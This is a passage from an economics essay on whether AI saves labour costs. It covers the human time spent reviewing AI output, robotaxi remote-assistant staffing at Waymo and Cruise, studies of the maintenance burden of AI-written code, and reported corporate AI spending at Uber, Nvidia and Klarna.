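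AI also gets cheaper faster than robots or electric motors did. But a lower price reduces only the part of the cost it applies to. A free robot arm would save at most a fifth of the initial cost. In the invoice example, a free model would save $2,000 of the $65,000 yearly cost, or about 3%. Cheaper AI would speed up adoption much more if it also did the integration and upkeep.

The timing of the costs differs too. A factory can often leave a working robot alone until it breaks or the product changes, and one robot maker put the innovation cycle for robot arms at about seven years. The rented language models described earlier lasted 12 to 29 months before their suppliers shut them down. A firm that uses one may spend much less to start than a factory does, but it has to retest its system every year or two, even if nothing in its own business has changed.

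## How much human supervision does a working AI system need?

In the invoice example, monitoring and corrections took $23,000 worth of people's time a year. The history of software and robots is little help in judging whether that figure is realistic. This time matters a great deal for jobs because every hour is one the firm had hoped to save.

### The arithmetic of checking

The review share is the human time spent checking and correcting AI output, as a fraction of the time a person would need to do the task unaided. If a lawyer needs an hour to write a letter and 15 minutes to check and fix an AI's draft, the review share is 0.25. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, build this into a rule. A firm uses AI for a task when

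c + v × w < w

Here c is the cost of computing for one acceptable result, including failed attempts, v is the review share, and w is what the firm would pay a person to do the whole task. Subtracting v × w from both sides gives the most that the firm can afford to pay for computing:

c < (1 − v) × w

For a task that takes an hour at $30, the cutoff works out as follows.

| Review share | Cutoff for computing cost | Saving if computing costs $2 | Saving if computing is free |
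| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | $27 | $25 | $27 |
| 0.5 | $15 | $13 | $15 |
| 0.9 | $3 | $1 | $3 |

At a review share of 0.9, even free AI would save only a tenth of the pay. A firm would then gain more from AI that needs slightly less checking than from cheaper AI. Cutting the review share from 0.9 to 0.8 would raise the saving from $1 to $4, while free AI would raise it only to $3.

The review share also affects how much paid hours fall. If a firm hands 60 percent of its work to AI and the review share is 0.5, paid hours fall by only 30 percent.

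The rule assumes that the reviewer earns the same as the person who used to do the work, but the reviewer is often more senior. If a partner who costs twice as much as a junior lawyer checks AI drafts of documents the junior used to write, a review share of 0.5 eliminates the saving. If checking takes longer than doing the task, the AI saves no money even if it is free.

Esposito and Zhang assume that the firm has already connected the AI to its systems. If it hasn't, they note, the savings must also cover that investment. The invoice example shows how much this assumption matters. People spent 700 hours on monitoring and corrections, compared with 2,000 hours to enter the invoices by hand, so the review share was 0.35. Computing cost 10 cents an invoice, well below the cutoff of about $1.95. The firm still lost $5,000 a year, because set-up, updating and integration repair cost more than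 the system saved.

### When checking stays expensive

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking AI's work will become the main limit on what AI can usefully do. Computing and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, but they say the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience.

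William Baumol described a similar pattern, which economists call cost disease. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, while factories need far fewer workers for the same output, so concerts become expensive compared with goods. AI could have a verification cost disease, in which checking its work stays expensive as computing gets cheaper. Suppose checking a task costs $15 and computing falls from $10 to $1. The total falls from $25 to $16, and the share spent on checking rises from 60 to 94 percent. Cheaper computing can then save at most another $1 per task.

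Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of people who can check AI output. Experts learned their trade by doing routine work, and firms that automate that work will train fewer experts.

They worry less that firms will hold back than that firms will go ahead without checking. Some work is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and they call this the "Runaway Risk Zone". A firm gains by checking a result only if

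p × L > v × w

where p is the chance of a mistake and L is what an undetected mistake costs the firm. (This assumes that the check catches every mistake.) Suppose it costs $1.50 to check an invoice and the AI gets 5 percent of them wrong. If a mistake costs $10, checking saves an average of 50 cents and isn't worth it. If a mistake costs $100, checking saves $5 and is. But if suppliers or customers bear $80 of that $100, the firm's own expected loss is only $1, and it will skip the check even though everybody together would be better off with it.

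Deploying AI without checking its output would speed up labour substitution, at least until the mistakes came to light. Verification costs therefore slow down firms that have to pay for their own errors, but they don't guarantee a slow transition overall. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) adds the risks of unreliable output, broken rules and a damaged reputation to the cost of AI, and the risks of error, absence and resignation to the cost of a worker. Once these risks are included, an AI system that is cheaper to run can still be the more expensive choice.

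Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures how long people take to check anything. Catalini and colleagues have good reason to say that a person's attention is limited, but that limit doesn't determine how much attention each task needs, and firms have several ways of using less.

### Ways to check less

A firm can estimate the error rate by checking a sample of about 380 invoices, or about 2 percent of a year's 20,000. If checking an invoice takes half as long as entering it, sampling reduces the average review share to about 0.01. It leaves most individual mistakes uncorrected, which may be acceptable for office supplies but not for drug doses.

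Automatic tests can catch some of those mistakes without a reviewer. A short program can confirm that an invoice adds up and matches the purchase order. It can't tell whether the goods were any use, and someone has to keep the tests up to date. (Programmers rely heavily on such tests for AI-written code, which has review problems of its own.)

A second AI system can also review the first one's work. Suppose the first gets 10 invoices in 100 wrong and the reviewer catches 90 percent of ordinary mistakes. If the two fail independently, one wrong invoice gets through. If they misread the same kinds of invoice and the reviewer catches only 40 percent of the first system's mistakes, six get through. Catalini and colleagues expect shared blind spots to create false confidence. They may be right about some tasks, but a firm can test whether its own reviewer has this problem by having people check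 a sample of the invoices it approved.

Other tasks are naturally easy to check. An employee might take an hour to find the cheapest flight that fits three people's diaries, but only a minute to confirm that the AI's choice fits. A summary of a long contract is harder to check, because the reader may have to go through most of the contract to notice that the summary omits a clause. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first popular uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced results that people could judge in seconds.

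Together, these methods limit the verification problem to fewer tasks than Catalini and colleagues suggest. The problem remains serious where checking takes nearly as long as doing the work and where mistakes are expensive and hard to spot.

Another way to save human time is to have the machine request human help when its confidence is low. Robotaxis work this way, and there are better public figures on their supervision than on that of most office systems.

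### Waymo's remote assistants

A car run by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, drives itself and contacts a remote assistant when it meets an ambiguous situation. The assistant might confirm that a passenger has left the car, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car's software can reject the advice. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, published with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers. Assistants don't watch cars that haven't asked for help.

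On 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The fleet had 3,000 vehicles, so there was one assistant on duty for about every 43 vehicles. Human Progress took this as proof that the system handles most driving situations without human help.

That conclusion is reasonable, but 43 is too high for the number of moving cars one person supports, because at any time some of the 3,000 vehicles are charging, parked, or being cleaned or repaired. Waymo's mileage gives a better idea. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week, which is about 23,800 miles every hour, or 340 for each assistant on duty. The number of cars this represents depends on their average speed, which Waymo did not give.

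| Assumed average speed, including stops | Cars on the road at once | Cars per assistant | Full-time drivers for the same miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 mph | 2,400 | 34 | 10,000 |
| 15 mph | 1,600 | 23 | 6,700 |
| 25 mph | 950 | 14 | 4,000 |

(A full-time driver works 40 hours a week.)

Remote assistance therefore takes between 3 and 7 percent of the time that human drivers would need. Even the upper figure is a very low review share. These estimates may be slightly too low, because human drivers might have carried the same passengers with fewer empty miles. Nearly half the miles Waymo drives in California are without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

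Waymo has grown a lot since February. In September it completed 1.53 million rides in California, or about 357,000 a week, not far below its February figure of 400,000 a week for all its cities. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas by then and that it does not disclose its exact fleet sizes. There appears to be no public count of its assistants after February, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ratio has improved.

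### Cruise and China

Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars in 2023, according to a company statement to CNBC quoted in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. Cruise was counting cars in driverless operation, so the fair comparison is with the 14 to 34 in the table, and on that basis the work of supervision may not have fallen in three years. Comparing Cruise's figure with Waymo's 43 would suggest that it more than halved.

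Waymo told Markey that remote assistance requests per mile had fallen materially. The public figures are compatible with that, but they don't prove it. Gizmodo reported that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. At 15 mph, 3 percent of the time is about 7 seconds of help per mile. Waymo's 70 assistants could provide at most 10.6 seconds per mile if they were busy every moment of their shifts, and they are surely less busy than that.

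Cruise needed more assistants than the 2 to 4 percent figure suggests because requests come in clusters and passengers don't like to wait. If 200 cars each need help 3 percent of the time, an average of six need it at once. By the standard formula for staffing call centres, Cruise would need 13 assistants to answer 98 percent of requests immediately, or one for every 15 cars. (Cruise said it answered more than 98 percent within three seconds.) A fleet of 3,000 cars with the same need for help would require only 112 assistants, or one for every 27 cars, because random peaks in demand even out across a larger fleet. A robotaxi company can therefore improve its ratio by growing, even if its software stays the same. A firm with three AI agents and one person watching them is too small to benefit from this effect.

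The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allow fully autonomous taxis to use remote safety officers in designated areas, with a city's approval, if there is at least one officer for every three vehicles. Less autonomous taxis need an officer on board. The remote officers must be able to take control of the vehicle, which Waymo's assistants don't do.

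Under the Chinese rule, a robotaxi company could save at most two thirds of its drivers' hours, however good its cars were. Human Progress reports that the requirement has since loosened. Pony.ai, a Chinese operator, aims for one assistant for every 30 vehicles, according to AllMind's *Is There a Path for Pony AI to Achieve Profitability?*. A company's target is weak evidence of its actual staffing, however. China has drawn up new safety standards for autonomous vehicles that take effect in July 2027, according to CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

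### Work outside the ratio

Remote assistants are only a small part of the staff behind a robotaxi. Waymo's letter to Markey also lists mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, staff who get cars ready for passengers, security guards, depot managers and professional drivers who test the technology. The letter doesn't give a total for these workers. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, a depot worker interviewed by Reist (2026) describes an unpleasant cleaning job that a taxi driver would have done without being counted as a cleaner in any statistics.

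Some of the help a robotaxi needs comes from people the company doesn't pay, such as firefighters who check on a sleeping passenger because there is no driver to wake him. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger in Los Angeles who woke to find firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right.

Cruise provides the only figure that comes near a total. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that the company had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Keeping one remote assistant on duty around the clock takes about 4.2 employees on 40-hour weeks. At one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, that comes to 0.21 to 0.28 employees per car, less than a fifth of the 1.5. The other four fifths must have been doing other work, so many readers were wrong to conclude from this figure that people were secretly driving the cars.

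If Waymo needed as many operations workers per vehicle as Cruise did, it would employ 4,500 people for its 3,000 cars. Driving the same miles would take between 4,000 and 10,000 full-time drivers, so the net saving in labour could be between zero and 55 percent, compared with the 98 percent implied by the ratio of 43 alone. Waymo probably needs far fewer workers per vehicle than Cruise, which was running about 400 cars and still building up its service. Ordinary taxis also need mechanics and cleaning, so not all of this work is new.

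None of these figures include engineers. Engineers cost about the same whether the fleet has 300 cars or 30,000, so, like the fixed costs of a vision system, they make up a smaller share of the cost of a ride as the company grows. Contractors make the count even harder because many of them won't appear on Waymo's payroll. Waymo oversees its assistants in the Philippines through vendors, and outside partners run much of its local operations.

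### What companies would not disclose

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent seven American self-driving vehicle companies 14 questions about their remote staff. All seven refused to disclose how often those staff step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. They disclosed more about recruitment and rest. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, described 12-hour shifts, and Tesla described shifts with 7.5 hours of active work.

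Waymo treated its ratio of assistants to vehicles as a trade secret, even though its letter gave both the number of assistants and the size of the fleet. It withheld the number of requests per mile and how often an answer changes what the car does, on the grounds that competitors could use these figures to judge its engineering progress. That is plausible, and forecasters would want the figures for the same reason. Requests per mile would show whether the cars were becoming more independent, while the number of assistants on duty depends on the size of the fleet and how much spare capacity the company keeps.

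The replies show that a shortage of assistants can limit how many robotaxis operate. Zoox, whose letter appears alongside Interiano's, monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if the staff can't keep up.

Remote assistants also need supervision. Waymo retrains its assistants every six months, and its team leaders review a sample of their decisions. Tesla audits selected sessions every week. This work adds to the review share, but dropping it would be risky because assistants make mistakes. In one case that federal safety officials investigated, a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's office sees this as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The incident shows that the car doesn't always catch an assistant's mistake, though one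 case can't establish how often this happens.

Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate and is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. If Congress ever set a minimum ratio, as China did, the law would determine the review share, however much the software improved.

### Seventeen years

Waymo began in 2009, according to its job listing *Senior Manager*, so it took 17 years to reach the staffing it reported in February 2026. For much of that time its cars replaced no drivers. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who lives in San Francisco, recalls that Waymo and Cruise spent years driving around the city with people at the wheel to collect data and map the streets. Cars with nobody in the driver's seat came next and were common on the streets in 2022 and most of 2023.

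The review share fell abruptly over those years. With a safety driver on board, it is 1, or more than 1 if engineers are counted, however rarely the driver touches the wheel. Without the driver, it drops below 0.1. According to Cruise (2022), the company received California's permission to carry passengers in a pilot with drivers in February 2020 and in one without drivers in June 2021. Judging by the permit dates, nearly all of the possible saving in drivers' time came in those 16 months.

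Going from 20 cars per assistant to 40 saves only another 2.5 percent of a driver's time per car. Vogt said of Cruise's rate in 2023 that "there isn't a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further". At that point, a company could save more labour by reducing depot work than by reducing remote assistance.

Waymo also expanded much faster than it had developed. It said its fleet covered six cities in February 2026, and it was in 13 metropolitan areas by September. Reaching the first city where the cars could run without a driver took a long time, and a forecaster who extended the pace of the first 15 years would have badly underestimated the expansion in the next two.

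Most office work should get through the supervised stage sooner than driving did, because mistakes rarely kill anyone and a firm seldom needs a permit to stop checking. But while a robotaxi can pull over and request help when its software can't determine what to do, an AI system that misreads an invoice without flagging any uncertainty gives no such warning, so the firm has to keep paying people to look for the mistake.

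## Does software written by AI cost more to maintain?

AI has probably taken over more paid hours in programming than in any other work. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) cites Google's report that AI produces 75 percent of its new code. Code stays in use after it is written, so if later maintenance costs offset the savings from automation, the effect should appear in software first. Evidence is also easier to get for software than for robotaxis, because many software projects publish a record of every change.

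### Shore's model

In *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* (2026), the software consultant James Shore models how maintenance work builds up as a team writes code. He assumes that each month of coding requires 10 days of maintenance in the following year and 5 days in every year after that, for as long as the code exists. Maintenance here excludes new features. Under these assumptions, a new team spends nearly all its time on new code, but maintenance takes more than half its time after two and a half years and nearly all of it after ten.

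Suppose that after three years the team gets an AI agent that doubles the amount of code it writes per day. The old code needs no more upkeep than before, so output roughly doubles at once. But the team also adds code twice as fast, and the extra upkeep takes time away from coding. In Shore's spreadsheet, after 19 months the team has only half as much time for coding as it had before the agent came, so output is back where it started. If AI-written code also needs twice as much upkeep per unit, each day of coding creates four times as much upkeep as before, and the gain is gone after five months. Giving up the agent doesn't solve the problem, because the code it wrote still needs maintaining.

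The 19-month figure sounds worse than it is, because Shore compares the team's output with its level just before the agent arrived, and output would have kept falling without the agent. The team doesn't produce less than it would have without AI until more than three years have passed.

Shore's inputs are assumptions, attributed to an imagined poll of 50 developers, and Shore says they fit what late-stage start-ups go through. If a month has 20 working days, code that took a month to write needs 30 days of upkeep over five years, or 1.5 times the writing time. The IBM mainframe data suggest that upkeep takes only about as long as the writing. Shore also assumes that code never goes out of use, whereas firms scrap many real systems within a few years. If code needed less upkeep or was scrapped sooner, the gain would last longer.

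The model also assumes that people still maintain code at their old speed. Shore mentions in a postscript that AI could speed up maintenance as well. If AI doubled the speed of both writing and maintaining code, the team would have twice as much new code to maintain, but this would take no longer than before, and maintaining the old code would take half as long. The team would then produce more than twice as much as it would have without AI, for as long as it kept using AI.

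So Shore's conclusion depends on how much upkeep AI-written code needs compared with human-written code, and on who does that upkeep. Researchers can study both in real projects.

### How often AI-written code changes

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files that AI agents had created in 100 popular GitHub projects with 508 files that people had created in the same projects at about the same time. Over at least six months of tracking, the AI files received 1,543 changes, 9 percent fewer than the 1,695 made to the human files. The gap was wider for bug fixes, with 181 for the AI files and 284 for the human ones.

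Sawada and colleagues point out that a file nobody changes may be well written, but may also be one that nobody uses or understands. Developers may also have written the most important files themselves. The gap was widest in the first month and narrowed from the fourth, so a longer study might not find one.

Xia and Miller got a less favourable result. They tracked every line added to 182 projects over 13 months, up to May 2026. Overall, AI-written lines changed or disappeared about as often as human-written ones, but bug fixes and other corrections affected AI-written lines at a 49 percent higher rate. The absolute numbers are small. Within 180 days of being added, 4.0 percent of AI lines had changed in a bug fix, compared with 2.7 percent of human lines.

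Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) reran five published designs, including these two, on one set of 2,802 contributions to 215 projects. When they used simple keyword rules to decide which changes were corrections, AI code received 32 percent fewer corrections than human code. When they used language models instead, it received 37 percent more. Neither difference was statistically significant. Keyword rules misclassify changes because developers use words loosely. For example, one change labelled "fix" only tidied the code's layout so that it would pass an automatic style check.

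A few very large contributions can also determine the result. One contribution contained 42 percent of the lines that Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, wrote in the data, and very few of the lines in that contribution changed later. An analysis of Devin's code that counts every line equally therefore depends heavily on that contribution.

Rahman and colleagues then checked which results held across 88 combinations of methods. Code from agents that a developer directs, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code before anyone changed it. They found no reliable difference for Devin, but only 31 projects contained both its code and human code, so they could have missed even a threefold difference. In both AI and human code, about a quarter of the changes fixed a defect.

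*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 contributions for 90 days and found no agent whose code needed more follow-up work per line than human code. Projects reversed Codex's contributions about half as often as human ones, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often.

Together, these studies suggest that AI code needs changing about as often as human code, with perhaps more bug fixes. This applies only to code that projects have accepted. Reviewers reject agents' contributions more often than people's, and none of these figures include the time spent reviewing the rejected ones. Rates per line also don't count the extra upkeep if an agent uses 300 lines for a feature that a person would write in 200.

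None of the studies measured hours, either. The older counts of changes by Schach and colleagues have the same weakness, but it could matter more for software written by AI, because a programmer may need longer to fix code that no colleague wrote.

### Debt that automatic checks can find

Unfixed faults in code are also a kind of technical debt. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, looked for them in 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) from 6,299 projects. Each commit carried a mark identifying one of five AI assistants. The researchers ran automatic checking programs on the code before and after every commit to find which problems it had added or removed.

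About 9 percent of the commits added at least one problem, and together they added 484,366.

| Type of problem | Share of problems added | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code smells | 89.3% | A variable that nothing uses, or code that hides every error |
| Correctness | 6.0% | A reference to a variable that doesn't exist |
| Security | 4.7% | A database query that an outsider could tamper with |

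Code smells are signs of poor structure, which makes code harder to understand or change but doesn't usually stop it from working. Correctness problems can do more damage. In one case, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the program crashed when it reached that line. A person fixed it three weeks later.

Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could trace, 22.7 percent were still in the latest version of the project. The share was about the same for problems more than nine months old (22.8 percent) as for those less than three months old (21.3 percent), though it varied in between. Developers may therefore remove most problems early and leave the rest. The true survival rate could be somewhat higher or lower, because the researchers counted a problem as gone when someone had deleted the whole file, and about one in seven of the problems they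 checked by hand was a false alarm.

The same AI commits also removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than they added. But they added more correctness problems than they removed, and about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. Liu and colleagues decided they couldn't reliably build a comparison group of human commits, so these numbers don't show whether people would have left more technical debt or less.

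He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. After adoption, warnings from an automatic checker rose by 30 percent relative to the comparison group over the same months, and code complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42 percent. In the first month, the Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain had disappeared after two months.

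This resembles Shore's model, but it happened far too quickly for upkeep to be the main cause. He and colleagues estimate that complexity would have had to rise about threefold to cancel the gain in speed. They think many developers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. They can't confirm this from their data, because they identified adopters by a settings file, which stays in the project even if nobody uses the editor anymore.

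Most of the extra warnings arose because the projects had more code. Once He and colleagues adjusted for project size, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, though complexity was still about 9 percent higher. The data end in August 2025, so they cover much weaker agents than those available now.

### When agents build on their own work

Counts of warnings don't show whether the next change to the code gets harder. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, using a benchmark called SWE-Maintain. They built it from the histories of 50 software projects written in Python. It contains 100 sequences of three tasks, such as fixing a bug and then adding a feature.

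An agent attempts the second and third tasks in each sequence twice, once starting from the code the project's developers had written by that point and once from the code the agent itself left after the earlier tasks. The task and the tests are the same both times, so on average any difference in success comes from the starting code.

The researchers tested five coding systems, each with two language models. All ten combinations solved fewer tasks when they built on their own work, by an average of 5.6 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. On the first task, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction.

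When the agent also had to keep the tests from earlier tasks passing, its success rate was 33.6 percent working from the developers' code and 19.6 percent working from its own. The gap was mostly due to earlier mistakes, as in 68 percent of cases the agent's own code already failed some earlier test before the next task began.

| Agent's own code at the start of the task | Cases | All tests pass at the end, from developers' code | All tests pass at the end, from agent's own code |
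| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, the penalty disappeared, and the agents' code was not noticeably harder to work with than the developers' code.

One of the exceptions was a project in which an agent had to make a scheduling program work with a newer version of Python. The developer had made a single correction that covered the whole file, but the agent changed only the lines that the task used. Its code passed the tests for that task and the next one. Then the project added code that relied on the developer's wider correction, and most of the tests for the third task failed.

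SWE-Maintain probably overstates the penalty that a firm with good tests would face. The agents couldn't see the tests from earlier tasks, so they had no direct way of knowing what they had broken. In most well-run projects an agent can run the existing tests before it finishes. The two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were also behind the best available in October 2026, and a stronger model should leave fewer failures for the next task. On the other hand, the projects were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and the gap grew from the second task to the third. Three tasks are too few to tell how far it would grow over several years.

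Better models may not remove the penalty altogether. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tested four frontier models on pairs of successive tasks and found that building on agent code lowered success more often than building on human code did. A subtle change in the program's behaviour was the clearest warning sign in the code. Standard measures of maintainability explained little of the difference.

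Pan, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that neither the size nor the complexity of an agent's earlier change predicted when the next task would fail. The debt that Liu and He measured is therefore a weak guide to how much trouble the code will later cause an agent. People may still find complex code slower to read.

### How much of the saving comes back

Shore's team uses AI to write twice as much software. A firm that wants the same software from fewer people doesn't have twice as much code to maintain. Suppose a team of ten programmers works a total of 200 days a month, half on coding and half on maintenance, which is the split Shore's team reaches after about two and a half years. AI halves the time they need for coding.

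| Upkeep for the same software (invented figures) | Coding days | Upkeep days | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| With AI, upkeep unchanged | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| With AI, a quarter more upkeep | 50 | 125 | 175 |
| With AI, twice the upkeep | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| With AI, half the upkeep | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The team saves 50 days a month if upkeep stays the same, and it loses the whole saving only if upkeep rises by more than half. The measurements suggest a smaller rise. In Lientz and Swanson's larger survey, fixing faults took up about half of the time spent on upkeep. If AI code needs 49 percent more fixes, as Xia and Miller found, and each fix takes as long as before, upkeep rises by about a quarter, which uses up half of the saving. On Sawada's figures, the team would keep all of the saving.

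The full effect would take years to arrive, because at first most of the code the team maintains is still human-written. A firm that cut staff as soon as coding got faster might find a year or two later that it had cut too many people.

Shore's five-month case, with twice the upkeep per unit, has little support in these studies. His milder case, with unchanged upkeep per unit, is more realistic, but it describes a team that keeps gaining software in return for its extra upkeep. An economist counting jobs would record more maintenance work at that firm, even though AI had made each piece of software cheaper to produce.

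### Can agents take over the maintenance?

In the last row of the table, where AI halves the upkeep as well as speeding up coding, the saving is twice that from faster coding alone. So far people have done most of the upkeep. Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83 percent of the changes to AI-written files, and Rahman and colleagues put the figure at 88 percent. Both studies cover code that agents wrote before August 2025, with follow-up to the end of 2025 or January 2026.

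Xia and Miller, whose data run to May 2026, found that agents made close to half of the bug fixes to AI-written lines. Some of this may reflect rapid progress, but Xia and Miller chose projects that used agents regularly, and they counted the lines changed rather than the number of changes. Counting lines doesn't by itself explain the gap with Rahman's data, where agents made less than 10 percent of the line changes.

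These shares measure how developers chose to use agents, not what agents can do. Rahman and colleagues examined 20 of the changes that Copilot had made to its own earlier code and found that 14 were real maintenance, such as a later feature or an unrelated fix. Of 20 such changes by Devin, 14 continued the original job.

In SWE-Maintain, agents almost never repaired the failures they inherited, but they hadn't been asked to and couldn't see the failing tests. A fair trial of agents as maintainers would give them those tests and tell them to fix the failures. The result does show that agents left alone tend to build on their mistakes, so someone has to notice the failure and turn it into a task.

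AI agents will probably take over most routine upkeep in projects with thorough tests, especially as they become able to finish longer tasks. Tests can check whether an updated software package or a repaired connection works. Deciding what the program should do is harder to hand over, and the tests have to change whenever that decision does. Many older business systems have few tests, so their owners would have to write some before agents could take over the upkeep.

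Review will take up some of the time saved. In Xia and Miller's data, AI-written code needed about 6 percent more changes relative to human code for every additional 10 percentage points of contributions that a project accepted without review. The link is weak, since all the project characteristics they examined explained only 6 percent of the variation between projects, but it gives firms a reason to keep reviewing code.

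## Have firms that replaced staff with AI saved money?

Firms that replace call-centre staff with AI leave no public record like the ones for software, so outsiders have to rely mostly on what managers announce. Managers made many announcements in 2025 and 2026. Some complained that AI cost more than people, and others restored posts they had cut. These complaints concern different costs. In the yearly cost test, the bill for using a model is R, and supervision is part of upkeep. The test leaves out lost quality because it assumes that the system works as well as the person it replaces.

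### Two famous bills

In April 2026 Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the company had already used up its AI budget for the year, largely on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Fortune (2026) reported that the budget was for AI coding tools and lasted four months, while Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, says it lasted only for the first quarter. Uber hasn't disclosed the size of the budget (DoNews, *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？*, 2026), so the overrun shows only that Uber underestimated how much its engineers would use the tools after it encouraged them with a leaderboard.

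Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, with exceptions on request. It also looked for waste. Uber's own account from August splits the bill into six factors:

number of people × sessions each person starts × turns in a session × requests in a turn × tokens in a request × price of a token

Because the factors multiply, the bill falls by almost half if turns, requests and tokens each fall by a fifth. Uber sent small tasks to cheaper models and capped sessions at 400,000 tokens. It also stored the earlier part of a session for an hour instead of five minutes, so that the company didn't pay full price for the model to reread that part after an engineer took a break. For a fixed model, the cost of 1,000 requests fell by 34 percent from its peak. Weekly requests to agents were 9.4 times as high in August as in February, but total spending had been roughly stable since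 April.

Rogelberg (2026) reports in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that Neppalli Naga said Uber had not done this by restricting access. His claim is hard to reconcile with the monthly limit.

It is unclear whether AI has saved Uber money. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that he couldn't yet connect heavier use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers. Agents now submit more than 70 percent of Uber's code changes, but the company's account includes no savings on pay to offset its spending on AI.

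Bryan Catanzaro, vice president of applied deep learning at the chipmaker Nvidia, said that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees", according to Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026). PC Gamer's *Nvidia's VP of deep learning says AI workers are already* notes that he could have meant the total cost or the cost of an average amount of work. The total seems more likely, because a team that develops AI models needs a lot of computing for its experiments, however few people it employs. If so, his remark doesn't show that AI costs more than employees doing the same work.

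### How unusual the heavy users are

Some programmers run up very large AI bills, though most firms spend almost nothing by comparison. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) cites reports of monthly token bills above $150,000 and quotes an engineer in Stockholm who thinks his use of Claude costs more than his salary.

Two good sources cover what firms spend on AI. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and spending software, has data on what more than 70,000 American businesses pay AI vendors, and its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* gives the amounts per employee. For *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives in March for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. Their question also covered hardware, training and support from IT staff, so the answers include some integration and upkeep costs.

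| AI spending per employee per year | Ramp | Barrero and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median firm | $137 | $200 or less |
| Average | – | $2,068 |
| Top 10 percent of firms | $7,332 | $2,800 or more |
| Top 1 percent of firms | $89,388 | – |

(Ramp's monthly figures are multiplied by 12. The second column shows what executives expected to spend in 2026.)

The two medians are close, considering that one comes from payments and the other from managers' answers. At $30 an hour, saving an employee just under seven hours a year would cover $200, and saving about 69 hours would cover the average of $2,068. According to Ramp, even the top 1 percent of firms spend less than half an engineer's salary per employee on AI.

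Fortune (2026) reports that the top 1 percent of spenders bring in about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. Spending is also concentrated within firms. *Our AI agent experience*, an opinion piece by Cohen and Joe Mohen (2026), cites a finding by the consultancy Accenture that fewer than a tenth of users and workflows account for most of the cost in nearly every deployment it examined. Cohen and Mohen estimate that an office worker who asks 30 questions a day uses about $6 worth of tokens a month.

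The median firm's AI bill is tiny, but that firm has probably replaced nobody, so its bill is a poor guide to what replacing staff costs. A firm that hands whole jobs to agents will spend more. However, answering a customer or reading an invoice takes far fewer tokens than programming, where agents read and rewrite large amounts of text for hours. Usage bills are therefore unlikely to explain why a firm failed to save money by automating office work.

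### Klarna's customer service

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI was handling two thirds of its customer-service chats. Fortune (2024) reports that Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and expected a gain of $40 million. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that year that the company had shrunk from 5,000 employees to 3,800.

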